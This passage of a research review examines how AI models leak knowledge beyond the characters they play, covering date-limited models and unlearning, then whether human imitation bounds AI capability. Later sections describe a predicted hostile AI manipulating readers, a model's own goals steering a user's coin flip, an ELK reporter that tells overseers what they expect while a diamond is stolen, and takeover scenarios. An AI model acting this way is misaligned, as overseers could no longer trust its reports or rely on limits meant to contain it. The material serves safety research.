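The base model's leakage in the story version is the crucial result. That result would mean little if the base model could not understand the hidden speech, so researchers would have to check this first, as Zhang did with translations. They would also need base models trained on little or no chatbot output, because a model trained on many chatbot conversations may have learned an assistant's habits before any assistant training. Both causes may contribute, in which case the assistant would leak more than the base model in both versions, and both models would leak more in the story.

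## Leaving the knowledge out instead of asking for silence

None of these causes matters if the model never had the knowledge. A developer can try to leave it out of the context and the training data instead of telling the model to withhold it.

Telling a model to withhold knowledge doesn't guarantee that it will. The model first has to work out which facts to withhold, and it can get this wrong. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked models to select the facts that met a condition and then put them in chronological order. Most failures came from selecting the facts, although GPT-5 made no mistakes at medium or high reasoning effort. Even a model that correctly identifies what to withhold may still use it in its answer.

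Leaving a fact out guarantees that the character's answers don't depend on it, as long as nothing else in the context or the training data gives it away. The model would then have had the same context and weights whatever the fact was. Even so, the answers may not resemble those of a real person who lacks the fact.

### A separate memory for each character

Zhang's game scenes included a record of what each character could perceive, which the software used to filter the scene. Novels have no such record, so Tang and colleagues built one for eight novels, including *Dracula* and *Treasure Island*. A language model divided the books into scenes and extracted 12,468 facts. Each fact has a subject, a relation, an object, a cause if the book gives one, and a list of the characters who could know it. A character can qualify for the list in four ways.

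| How the character could know the fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Taking part | Stangerson travels to Euston Station with Drebber in *A Study in Scarlet* |
| Observing | Jefferson Hope follows the two men and sees them arrive |
| Belonging to an organisation | Members of the Reform Club can see Phileas Fogg's photograph there |
| Common knowledge | Tom Sawyer and his friends know that summer evenings are long |

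Tang and colleagues checked the lists against the text. The model also wrote a first-person summary of every scene for each main character present, without access to later scenes. When someone asks the character a question, the software finds the relevant summaries. The model then writes questions about the details it still needs, and the software searches for answers only among the facts the character could know at that point in the story. These last two steps repeat until the model has enough to answer or reaches a limit. If the memories don't support an answer, the prompt tells the model to admit this in the character's voice.

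The test has 2,442 questions that the character could answer and 1,944 that it couldn't. For example, Dr Seward in *Dracula* should know that his escaped patient went to a deserted house, because he found the man there. He should decline to say whom Lucy was imitating before her illness worsened, because she mentioned it only in her diary. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini.

| What the model could use | Correct answers to what the character could know | Declined what the character could not know |
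|---|---|---|
| A character profile only | 36.4% | 38.2% |
| An ordinary search of the book | 63.8% | 10.0% |
| The full system | 68.1% | 81.2% |
| The full system, searching all facts | 55.0% | 49.8% |
| The full system with randomised lists | 30.5% | 77.2% |

An ordinary search helps the character answer, but it also retrieves other characters' secrets. Limiting the search to facts the character knows improved the answers and reduced leaks, presumably because it also removed irrelevant facts.

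These scores somewhat overstate how well the system works. The correct answers in the test depend on the same lists that the software uses for its search, so the test shows that the model keeps to the lists but not that the lists are right. Tang and colleagues leave checks by independent readers to future work.

The full system still answered 18.8% of the questions it should have declined. *Dracula* was very likely in GPT-5 mini's training data, and filtering the search can't remove what the model learned from it. But memory alone doesn't seem to explain most of these errors, since the same model made far fewer of them without the stored facts. The retrieved facts may make the model more likely to guess, or may trigger recall of other text from its training. Tang and colleagues don't report how many of the answers it should have withheld were true, which would help distinguish guessing from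 recall. Repeating the test with a novel published after the model's training cutoff would also help.

### Models whose training stops at a date

To keep knowledge out of a model's weights, developers have to leave it out of the training data, and the easiest way to sort text is by date. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained two models for each year from 1999 to 2024, ChronoBERT for classifying text and ChronoGPT for writing it. The first pair learned from 7 billion tokens of text published before 2000. Each later pair started from the previous year's models and trained on newer text, which totaled 65 billion tokens across all years. ChronoBERT has only 149 million parameters and ChronoGPT 124 million, compared with 8 billion for a small Llama model.

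To check the cutoffs, He and colleagues asked ChronoBERT to fill in the name of the president who took office after each election. No version named a president who was first elected after its cutoff. The 2020 version correctly named Donald Trump for the 2024 election, but he was already president in its training data.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) extended the check to chat versions. These models correctly completed sentences about major events in 76 of 80 cases when the event came before their cutoff, and in none of 76 cases when it came after. The version trained up to 2013 completed a sentence about 2020 with "Asian flu". Testing a handful of famous events can't rule out smaller leaks, though.

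Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve larger models from scratch, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and learned from about 100 billion tokens. The researchers sorted web pages by the date a program copied them from the internet. A page copied in 2015 may be much older, but it can't contain news from 2016. To verify the cutoffs, the researchers measured how well the models predicted company headlines from each quarter. The 2020 model's predictions got steadily worse from around the end of its training data, and the other models' predictions did the same at their own cutoffs.

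Instruction tuning could undo this work, because the usual examples come from modern writers and chatbots. He and colleagues screened existing examples with GPT-4.1 and kept only those it labeled, with full confidence, as containing nothing from after 1999. Yan and colleagues used a model to turn each year's documents into about 60,000 questions and answers. The model could use only words from the document and basic connecting words, and a program rejected anything else. This rule keeps out later names and terms, although the choice of questions still came from a modern model.

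The cutoff itself does little to reduce a model's ability. The 1999 ChronoBERT scored 84.7 on a standard set of language tasks, compared with 84.5 for the original BERT, an ordinary model from 2018. The DatedGPT chat models averaged about 40% on seven benchmarks, similar to other models of their size. But all of these models are small, and less text is available to train them. The chat versions of ChronoGPT won only 13% to 17% of comparisons with an ordinary chatbot of similar size trained on about 31 times as much text. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, DatedGPT did no better than guessing, so it would lack much of the economics needed to play an economist from 2015.

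A model that lacks a fact may still answer as if it had it. When asked about Claude Code, a product released in February 2025, the 2024 DatedGPT model made up an answer. A person who had never heard of Claude Code would probably have asked what it was.

These models may be more useful for measuring leakage than for playing characters, since they can show how often a model would be right without the knowledge. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above 2%. They measured how often a model rated a quarter with strong growth above one with weak growth, so guessing would score 0.5. A ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards, which it couldn't have read about. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute such scores to general expectations about dates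 and eras. A modern model could therefore score 0.60 without remembering anything. However, six of the seven modern models they tested did significantly better than ChronoGPT models trained only on text from before the year in question, which is better evidence of memory.

### Later knowledge in old books

Other researchers have moved the cutoff back a century. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of this text comes from books in Harvard's library. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, and mentions the Ranke-4B family, which has cutoffs between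 1913 and 1946.

Old documents are harder to date than copied web pages. Talkie's training data should end in 1930, but one version named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues identify modern documents with wrong dates and old books with later introductions or footnotes as likely sources of such leaks. They also found that modern AI systems for transcribing scanned pages tend to insert modern facts into the text.

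Luo and colleagues traced some of TypewriterLM's leaks to particular books. One leaked fact, that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably came from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. The library catalogue dated that volume to 1882, the year the series began, rather than to its own year. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which appears in a congressional journal that began in 1789.

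To estimate how common such leaks are, Luo and colleagues asked five historical models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. An answer counted if it included a correct detail that wasn't in the question.

| Chat model | Cutoff | Knew something about earlier events | Knew something about later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
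| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The leaks amount to about nine answers for talkie and seven for TypewriterLM, and some may be lucky guesses. The absence of leaks from TimeCapsuleLLM means little, because it showed almost no knowledge of earlier events either. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, the test also can't detect modern social values, which could affect a character's judgements without adding any facts.

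Talkie also picked up modern habits from its chat training. Levine and colleagues began with material such as old etiquette manuals and cookbooks, but then used one Claude model to judge talkie's replies and another to hold conversations with it. After this training, a smaller version of talkie wrote in the numbered lists typical of modern websites.

In ability, talkie is close to GPT-2 XL, a much smaller modern model from 2019. It scored 49.8% on a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, compared with 48.8% for GPT-2 XL and 65.9% for Qwen3-4B. Poor scans are part of the reason. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human ones, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The tests also favour modern models. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the everyday scenes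 in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%.

### Removing knowledge after training

Training a new model for every date is expensive, and there isn't enough old text to train one as capable as the best current models. Unlearning instead tries to remove knowledge from an existing model. In the study of inflation expectations, further training to remove the published figures reproduced the spread of real answers, but the method also taught the model about individual survey responses. It is also hard to prove that a fact has been removed, since a model may still use a fact it fails to state.

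Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, leave the large model's weights unchanged and correct its output as it writes:

1. They train one small model on the information to be forgotten, such as company mergers after a certain date.
2. They train a second small model on information to be kept.
3. Before each new token, all three models score every token that could come next.
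4. A program adds the difference between the two small models' scores to the large model's score.

With L for the large model's scores, the corrected score of a token is

L + α(keep − forget)

where α sets the strength of the correction. Since the scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, this is the same as multiplying the large model's probability for each token by (keep/forget)^α and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

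Suppose that a model has to pretend it is the end of 2014 and say which company Intel might buy. It knows that Intel bought Altera in 2015, so it gives Altera a probability of 0.9 and another company 0.1. The "forget" model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and the "keep" model 0.2 and 0.8. With an α of 1, the corrected probability of Altera is

(0.9 × 0.2/0.8) / (0.9 × 0.2/0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8/0.2) = 0.36

With an α of 2, the probability would be only about 0.03. If a well-informed analyst in 2014 would have said 0.36, the stronger correction makes the model avoid the right answer, which is also a form of leakage. Merchant and Levy's second method carries the same risk because it bans the tokens on which the small models differ most, and those could include Altera, which an honest analyst could have guessed.

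They tested both methods on 41 real mergers with Gemma 3 27B and two small models of 4 billion parameters each. The large model named the actual target significantly less often, and its MMLU score hardly changed with the first method (77.9% to 77.6%) but fell to 75.1% with the second. The merger test doesn't show whether the model now named the target as often as someone who didn't know about the deal would. A separate benchmark on news articles has such a baseline, a model retrained without the articles. The corrected model came at least as close to that baseline as earlier unlearning methods did.

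Running the two small models adds about 30% to the computation for each token. The small models also have to predict the same format as the large model. If one predicts a ticker symbol where the large model is about to write a company's name, the correction may be mostly noise. More fundamentally, someone has to supply text about everything the large model should leave out. For mergers this is a list of deals, but for the pandemic it would have to cover every consequence. The large model's weights still contain all of this knowledge, so anything the small models miss can influence its answers.

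### One person's knowledge

Even a perfect cutoff date would not give a model the knowledge of one person. TypewriterLM's training text contains roughly 40 billion words, which would take about 300 years to read at 250 words a minute without stopping. It includes scientific papers, parliamentary debates and court records. A farm labourer in 1913 had read very little of this, but he knew his neighbours, his fields and his employer's temper, which the text doesn't cover. The text is also mostly American and British, so the model may not represent someone in Calcutta or Cairo well.

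Most characters have no suitable collection of text. A model can't learn fluent English only from what a weak algebra pupil has read, and text rich enough to teach it English may also teach it algebra. Limiting the text to what was written before a certain date can't separate a survey respondent who has never heard of a food additive from a neighbour who has. Kang and colleagues propose a supervisor that would accept an answer only as often as someone like the character would know it. This avoids the need for a collection but requires an estimate of what people know.

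Combining a historical model with a filtered context could leave out more knowledge than either does alone. To play a village doctor of 1913, for example, TypewriterLM could receive only the letters and conversations that had reached him. It would then have no information about penicillin or the secrets his patients had kept from him. Its training data would still include medical books he had never opened, and the developer would have to rely on an instruction to keep their contents out of his answers.

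## Whether simulating humans keeps a model within human abilities

A developer wants a simulated village doctor of 1913 to know no more than a real one did, for realism. Some AI safety researchers have considered a similar limit as a safety measure. If a model only ever produced what some human would have produced, it could do nothing beyond human ability, however capable it became. This capability bound, or limit on what a system can do, may fail if the model's own knowledge and skills leak into the people it simulates.

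### The argument and its conditions

The argument has three steps:

1. When someone asks a predictive model for a person's work, it produces what that person would have produced.
2. Every person's abilities have limits.
3. The model's output therefore has the same limits.

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a very capable model that only predicts, and propose having it predict useful work by humans, such as the papers that AI safety researchers would write under good conditions. Such a model might have a superhuman skill, but they expect that it wouldn't show the skill when predicting the present day, as long as nobody alive could plausibly do the task that well. They treat this limit mostly as a drawback, since rival systems wouldn't have it. Their case for the proposal's safety depends mainly on their belief that texts written only by humans are likely to be fairly safe.

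The limit they have in mind is also higher than "human ability" suggests. It is whatever a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in, say, five years. A model that wrote five years of such a group's research in an afternoon would stay within this limit, although no group of people could work that fast.

Hubinger and colleagues say the approach works only if the model is a predictor, and they are unsure whether it still is one after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model also has to predict a human and not another AI, and users can't ask for anything beyond what some conceivable group of people could do. The researchers acknowledge that the approach therefore stops working at some level of ability. They hope models below that level can help make the next ones safe.

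### When the likeliest author is an AI

The condition that Hubinger and colleagues most worry will fail is that the model predicts a human. An exceptionally strong game of chess most likely came from human players in 1990, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. A model continuing such a game will predict the moves of whoever probably played it. They also had a version of GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI, which ended with a statement that an AI writer had written it. The model's training as an assistant may have made this more likely.

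A calculation shows how quickly a request for better work can replace the human author. Suppose that AIs wrote 1% of the documents a model has learned to predict. If humans and AIs are equally likely to write a certain ordinary page, the chance that an AI wrote it is 1%. Now suppose that the prompt describes a brilliant result, which appears in one in a million human documents and one in ten AI documents. The chance of an AI author is then

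(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.999

The model would be right to predict an AI, and human limits would no longer apply to what it writes.

The predicted AI could also be hostile, and might write a text to manipulate its readers. This would be dangerous even if the model weren't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a model to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to do what a hostile superintelligence would do. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, even with only human abilities behind it.

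A prompt that describes something unlikely raises this risk even if it never mentions AI. A hostile superintelligence could fake almost any evidence, so it could explain anything a prompt describes. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that one already exists. If the prompt describes a breakthrough that humans had a one-in-a-million chance of making, a superintelligence is about 100 times more likely than human work to be the explanation.

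Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies. A prompt could describe a world where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, which makes powerful AI less likely. Developers could remove AI-written text from the training data, but a hostile AI might get humans to write what it wants. They could also train a model only on text from before a certain date, as the makers of TypewriterLM did, which limits the data but keeps the model from knowing what happened next. A model trained on newer data could instead simulate a different past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020. The curse of knowledge could then affect the whole simulated world, because the model's knowledge that there was no such war might pull its predictions back towards what really happened.

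### A chemist in 1995

Even a model predicting a human may not produce what that human would have produced. Suppose a model plays a chemist in 1995 who wants to join two molecules, one carrying a chemical group called an azide and the other an alkyne. Chemists had known for decades that these groups react when heated, usually giving a mixture of two products. In 2002, two research teams reported that with copper, the reaction is fast at room temperature and gives only one of the two products.

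If the simulated chemist recommends copper because the model has learned about the 2002 papers, a fact has leaked into the simulation. Had the papers reported that only silver worked, the chemist would have recommended silver. The advice is better than a real chemist in 1995 would probably have given, but just seven years later people discovered that copper works.

Now suppose someone gives the chemist the chemical sequences of a million newly discovered proteins and asks what shape each folds into. The chemist replies within a day and gets nearly all of them right. Laboratories around the world needed about half a century to determine the first 200,000 protein structures. Nobody has measured the shapes of these new proteins, so the model can't have looked up the answers. It must have worked them out with a skill like that of AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts protein shapes. No group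 of chemists could have done this in five years without such a program.

When a model playing a less-informed character leaks a fact that someone has published, its limit moves from the character's knowledge to the knowledge of everyone whose writing it has learned from. This could still do harm, for example if a developer relies on a simulated novice being unable to explain how to make a poison. A model can also combine facts from fields that no single chemist has studied, although a large enough group of specialists might have combined them too. A leaked fact would take the model beyond human abilities only if no human knew it, for instance because the model had found a pattern in published data that people had missed.

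A model that shows its own skills while playing a less skilled person stays within human abilities only if some human has those skills. When models played weak students in exams, their scores hardly changed, so they showed skills that a weak student lacks but many other people have. If a model with a superhuman skill failed in the same way, it would exceed human abilities. Skills are also harder to keep out of a model than facts. A developer can leave everything published after 1995 out of the training data, but a model may develop a skill that nobody who wrote its training data had.

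### Goals that belong to the model

A simulated person may also pursue goals that come from the model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the prompt, a user tells an AI assistant that a coin flip will decide its next task. If the coin lands heads, the assistant will calculate the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and if it lands tails, it will write a program that works out how to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The prompt ends just before the user says how the coin landed.

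Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The continuation was in the user's words, and the user can't influence a fair coin, but it matched the assistant's preferences. The pattern held across 50 versions with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped. The base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%.

Marks and colleagues leave open where this preference comes from. On one view, the model is like an operating system that runs characters but has no goals of its own. On another, the model does have its own goals and plays the assistant only as a mask. They also consider an "unfaithful actor", a further character who plays the assistant but uses the role for its own ends, like an actor who has Hamlet call for higher pay for actors.

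A leaked goal adds no ability, so any limit on what the model can do still holds. But it removes much of the reason for wanting that limit. Human-level ability is reassuring largely because most people use theirs for ordinary purposes. A simulated engineer with a real engineer's skills but a goal that no engineer has could do serious damage, especially if thousands of copies were running. In the coin experiment, the leaked preference was benign because it steered the text away from a poisoning, but the portrayal was still wrong.

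### Predicting a mistake without making it

In all of these leaks, the model has something the character lacks. Learning to predict humans might itself give a model superhuman abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained on human text can have reason to learn abilities that humans lack, because predicting someone can take more ability than being that person. An actress who knows you extremely well might guess which errors you will make and play them on stage without being as prone to error as you are.

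Training text also contains many things its writers did not have to predict, such as the results of an experiment or the events in a news story. A writer may spend hours on a passage, whereas the model has to predict each word with a fixed amount of computation.

In Yudkowsky's clearest example, somebody publishes a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The author of one line might pick 89 and 97, multiply them, and write

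8,633, 89, 97

To predict what follows 8,633, a model has to find its factors. This is easy with small numbers, but with very large ones it is far harder than the multiplication the writer did. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to factor the products of large primes. He uses the example to show that predicting text can require more ability than its writer had.

Yudkowsky also wrote that the task these models train on is harder than being a human, but several readers rejected this. One commented on his post that human brains also predict what their senses will receive, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard. Yudkowsky replied that he was only answering the claim that models can't become more capable than the text they learn from, and the objection doesn't refute his answer to that narrower claim.

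Another reader replied that a dangerous ability might never appear in the output. A text that manipulated people and took over the world would be a prediction error, because none of the people the model predicts would ever write it. Similarly, a brilliant actress playing you should still make your mistakes, and improvising a better answer than you would have given makes her performance less accurate.

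This reply works for the actress but not for the prime numbers, where the correct prediction is itself the superhuman answer. People with ordinary abilities can write every line of the training data because they know the factors before the product. But a prompt gives the product first, so if someone typed in a large number they couldn't factor, in the same format as the list, a perfect predictor would continue with its factors. Similarly, a good enough predictor could read the description of an experiment that nobody has carried out and write a correct results section.

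So "what that person would have produced" includes things the person measured, looked up or chose beforehand. The bound can hold only if the prompt describes someone who must work out the answer from the same information the model receives. Even a model with no leakage could exceed human ability if the prompt describes someone who already has the answer.

A model may also do better than the people it imitates by leaving out their mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found in *Transcendence* (2024) that chess models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 when they almost always chose the most probable move. This works like a majority vote, which cancels out individual players' blunders. In the paper's mathematical model, a perfect predictor that instead drew its moves at random from the predicted probabilities could not beat the best player.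 Whether a model stays within the abilities of the people it imitates therefore also depends on how it chooses among probable outputs, a setting any developer can change.

### Researchers' views in 2025 and 2026

Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the strongest recent defence of imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A model that took control and then let humanity die out would be a terrible imitation of a human, so a highly capable imitator should be less likely to do this.

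Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, two of which they trace to Yudkowsky. One of these two is that a model that can simulate people making plans must contain some planning procedure, which might produce a plan to gain control over humans as the best way to reach its goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a procedure only produces a plan for whatever goal and actions the simulation gives it. If a simulated manager plans to have computers built, the plan has no effect until someone sends the emails it calls for. An AI agent with an email account could send them, but if the imitation is good, they would be emails that a human manager might write.

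Another objection is that a model might continue a story in which a superintelligent AI takes over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human novelist can write that the machine succeeds but can't supply a plan that would work, because the novelist doesn't know one. The writer's ignorance is a safeguard here because the character can't be more capable than the writer, whereas the problem in role-play is that the writer knows more than the character. The safeguard disappears if the model expects an AI to have written the story, which is the case that worries Hubinger and colleagues.

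A third objection is that optimal behaviour is often a simpler concept than human behaviour, so a model might learn that instead. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model clever enough to take over the world could surely tell the two apart, and that its training would reward it for doing so. This is convincing for a model trained only to imitate people. An assistant told to play a weak student may also be able to tell the difference, but it has had further training that rewards right answers.

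Most current systems are of this second kind. According to a later review of Yudkowsky's post, the question of what a model trained only to predict human text could do had become academic by 2024, because developers now also use artificial data and reinforcement learning. When a developer rewards correct answers, the reward doesn't depend on whether a human could have found them. Marks and colleagues note that networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, without any human games. They think much more training of this kind could give language models goals that don't belong to any character. However, they had not noticed their account of assistants as characters becoming less accurate during 2025, when such training grew considerably.

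Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, is mainly worried about artificial superintelligence, which he expects to differ systematically from today's language models even if it grows out of research on them. If he is right, we would learn little about the most dangerous systems from a limit that comes from imitating humans. A reader of his post questioned whether imitation has the limits he assumes, since it is unclear how far beyond human behaviour a model that learned from humans could go.

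### When perfect withholding is the danger

So far, a good portrayal has been one that the model's extra knowledge doesn't affect, but sometimes the person asking the question needs that knowledge. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted pictures look best to people.

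This can go wrong if a series of actions lets a thief take the diamond and put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera, so that the picture still looks fine. To predict that picture correctly, the model must have inferred that someone will tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues want to train another part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions about what the model has inferred. People would provide the training answers for simple cases where they can be sure what happened.

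The training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" puts what the model has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video and answers with that. In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center, which also produced the original report, compares how the two reporters answer when asked whether the diamond is still there.

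| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and blocks the camera with a picture | A diamond | Yes | No |

In the simple cases used for training, both reporters give the same answers, so the training data doesn't distinguish between them. If the people who provide the answers make mistakes, the data favours the human simulator, because it copies those mistakes.

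By the standard used for role-play, the human simulator is faultless. Its answer is the same whether or not the diamond is gone, so its weight on the model's own knowledge in Camerer and colleagues' formula is zero. The diamond's owner would be better off with a reporter that suffered from the curse of knowledge. If it said the diamond was gone in 1% of answers when the diamond was safe and in 10% when it was gone, an owner who knew the 1% rate could ask many times and notice the increase.

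One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predicting model's internal activity. The prize results describe how this could fail. A reporter could use that activity as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a human would consider possible. Its answers would then vary without telling the owner anything about the diamond. Removing the secret from the model's context, the remedy that worked best for game characters, does not work here either, because the system needs the information to predict what the camera will show.

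The vault example also shows a weakness in the capability argument. The reporter says only what a human would say, but the same system chooses actions too complicated for people to follow, so the limit on its statements doesn't extend to its actions.

### From exam questions to superhuman skills

Nobody has yet measured whether a model's superhuman skill shows up when it simulates a human, so the evidence comes from tests of ordinary facts and exams. The exam results are the most direct evidence against the idea that simulating humans keeps a model within human abilities. When a model playing a weak student scores nearly as well as it normally does, the quality of its answers depends almost entirely on its own ability rather than the character's. Many people can answer the same questions, so the model has exceeded its character's ability but stayed within the human range. But nothing in these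 results suggests that a model would start holding back once it surpassed the best humans. If it didn't hold back, a chemist it simulated would give better answers than any real chemist.

However, the main exam study used short prompts, and almost all the models were assistants told to play someone. The arguments of Hubinger and colleagues and of Cohen and Hutter are about models that learned to predict or imitate people and were not later trained to give correct answers. Binz and colleagues found that base models predict people's responses slightly better than the assistants made from them, so a pure predictor might also play a weak student better. The exam results are therefore strong evidence against relying on an assistant merely told to act like a human, but much weaker evidence about pure predictors. For pure predictors, the prime number example is the more serious problem, because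 it would arise even if every prediction were perfect.

The game scenes are more encouraging, since several of the newest models hardly ever repeated what their characters couldn't have heard. But those models could still understand the hidden speech and had learned not to use it. In other models that had avoided using it, changing the layout of the same scene was enough to make them use it. A safety bound would have to hold for untried prompts, including those written by people who want to get around it. If the bound depends on the prompt asking for a human's work, those people can also leave out that request.

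Safety also requires far lower rates of failure than realism does. A pollster can tolerate a simulated respondent who knows too much once in a thousand answers. If a model reveals a dangerous superhuman skill once in a thousand answers, and each answer is independent of the others, the chance that it does so at least once in a thousand answers is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Chess would allow a more direct test, because computers play better than any human and can evaluate every move. Researchers could have a superhuman model play as someone rated 1300 and look for moves that real players of that strength almost never find. They would also need to check that it makes the same kinds of blunders as those players, since a strong player can lose on purpose without playing like a weaker one. Success in chess might not carry over to a field like chemistry, because the model could learn from millions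 of recorded games by players of every strength, while chemists have left no comparable record of the problems they tried and failed to solve.
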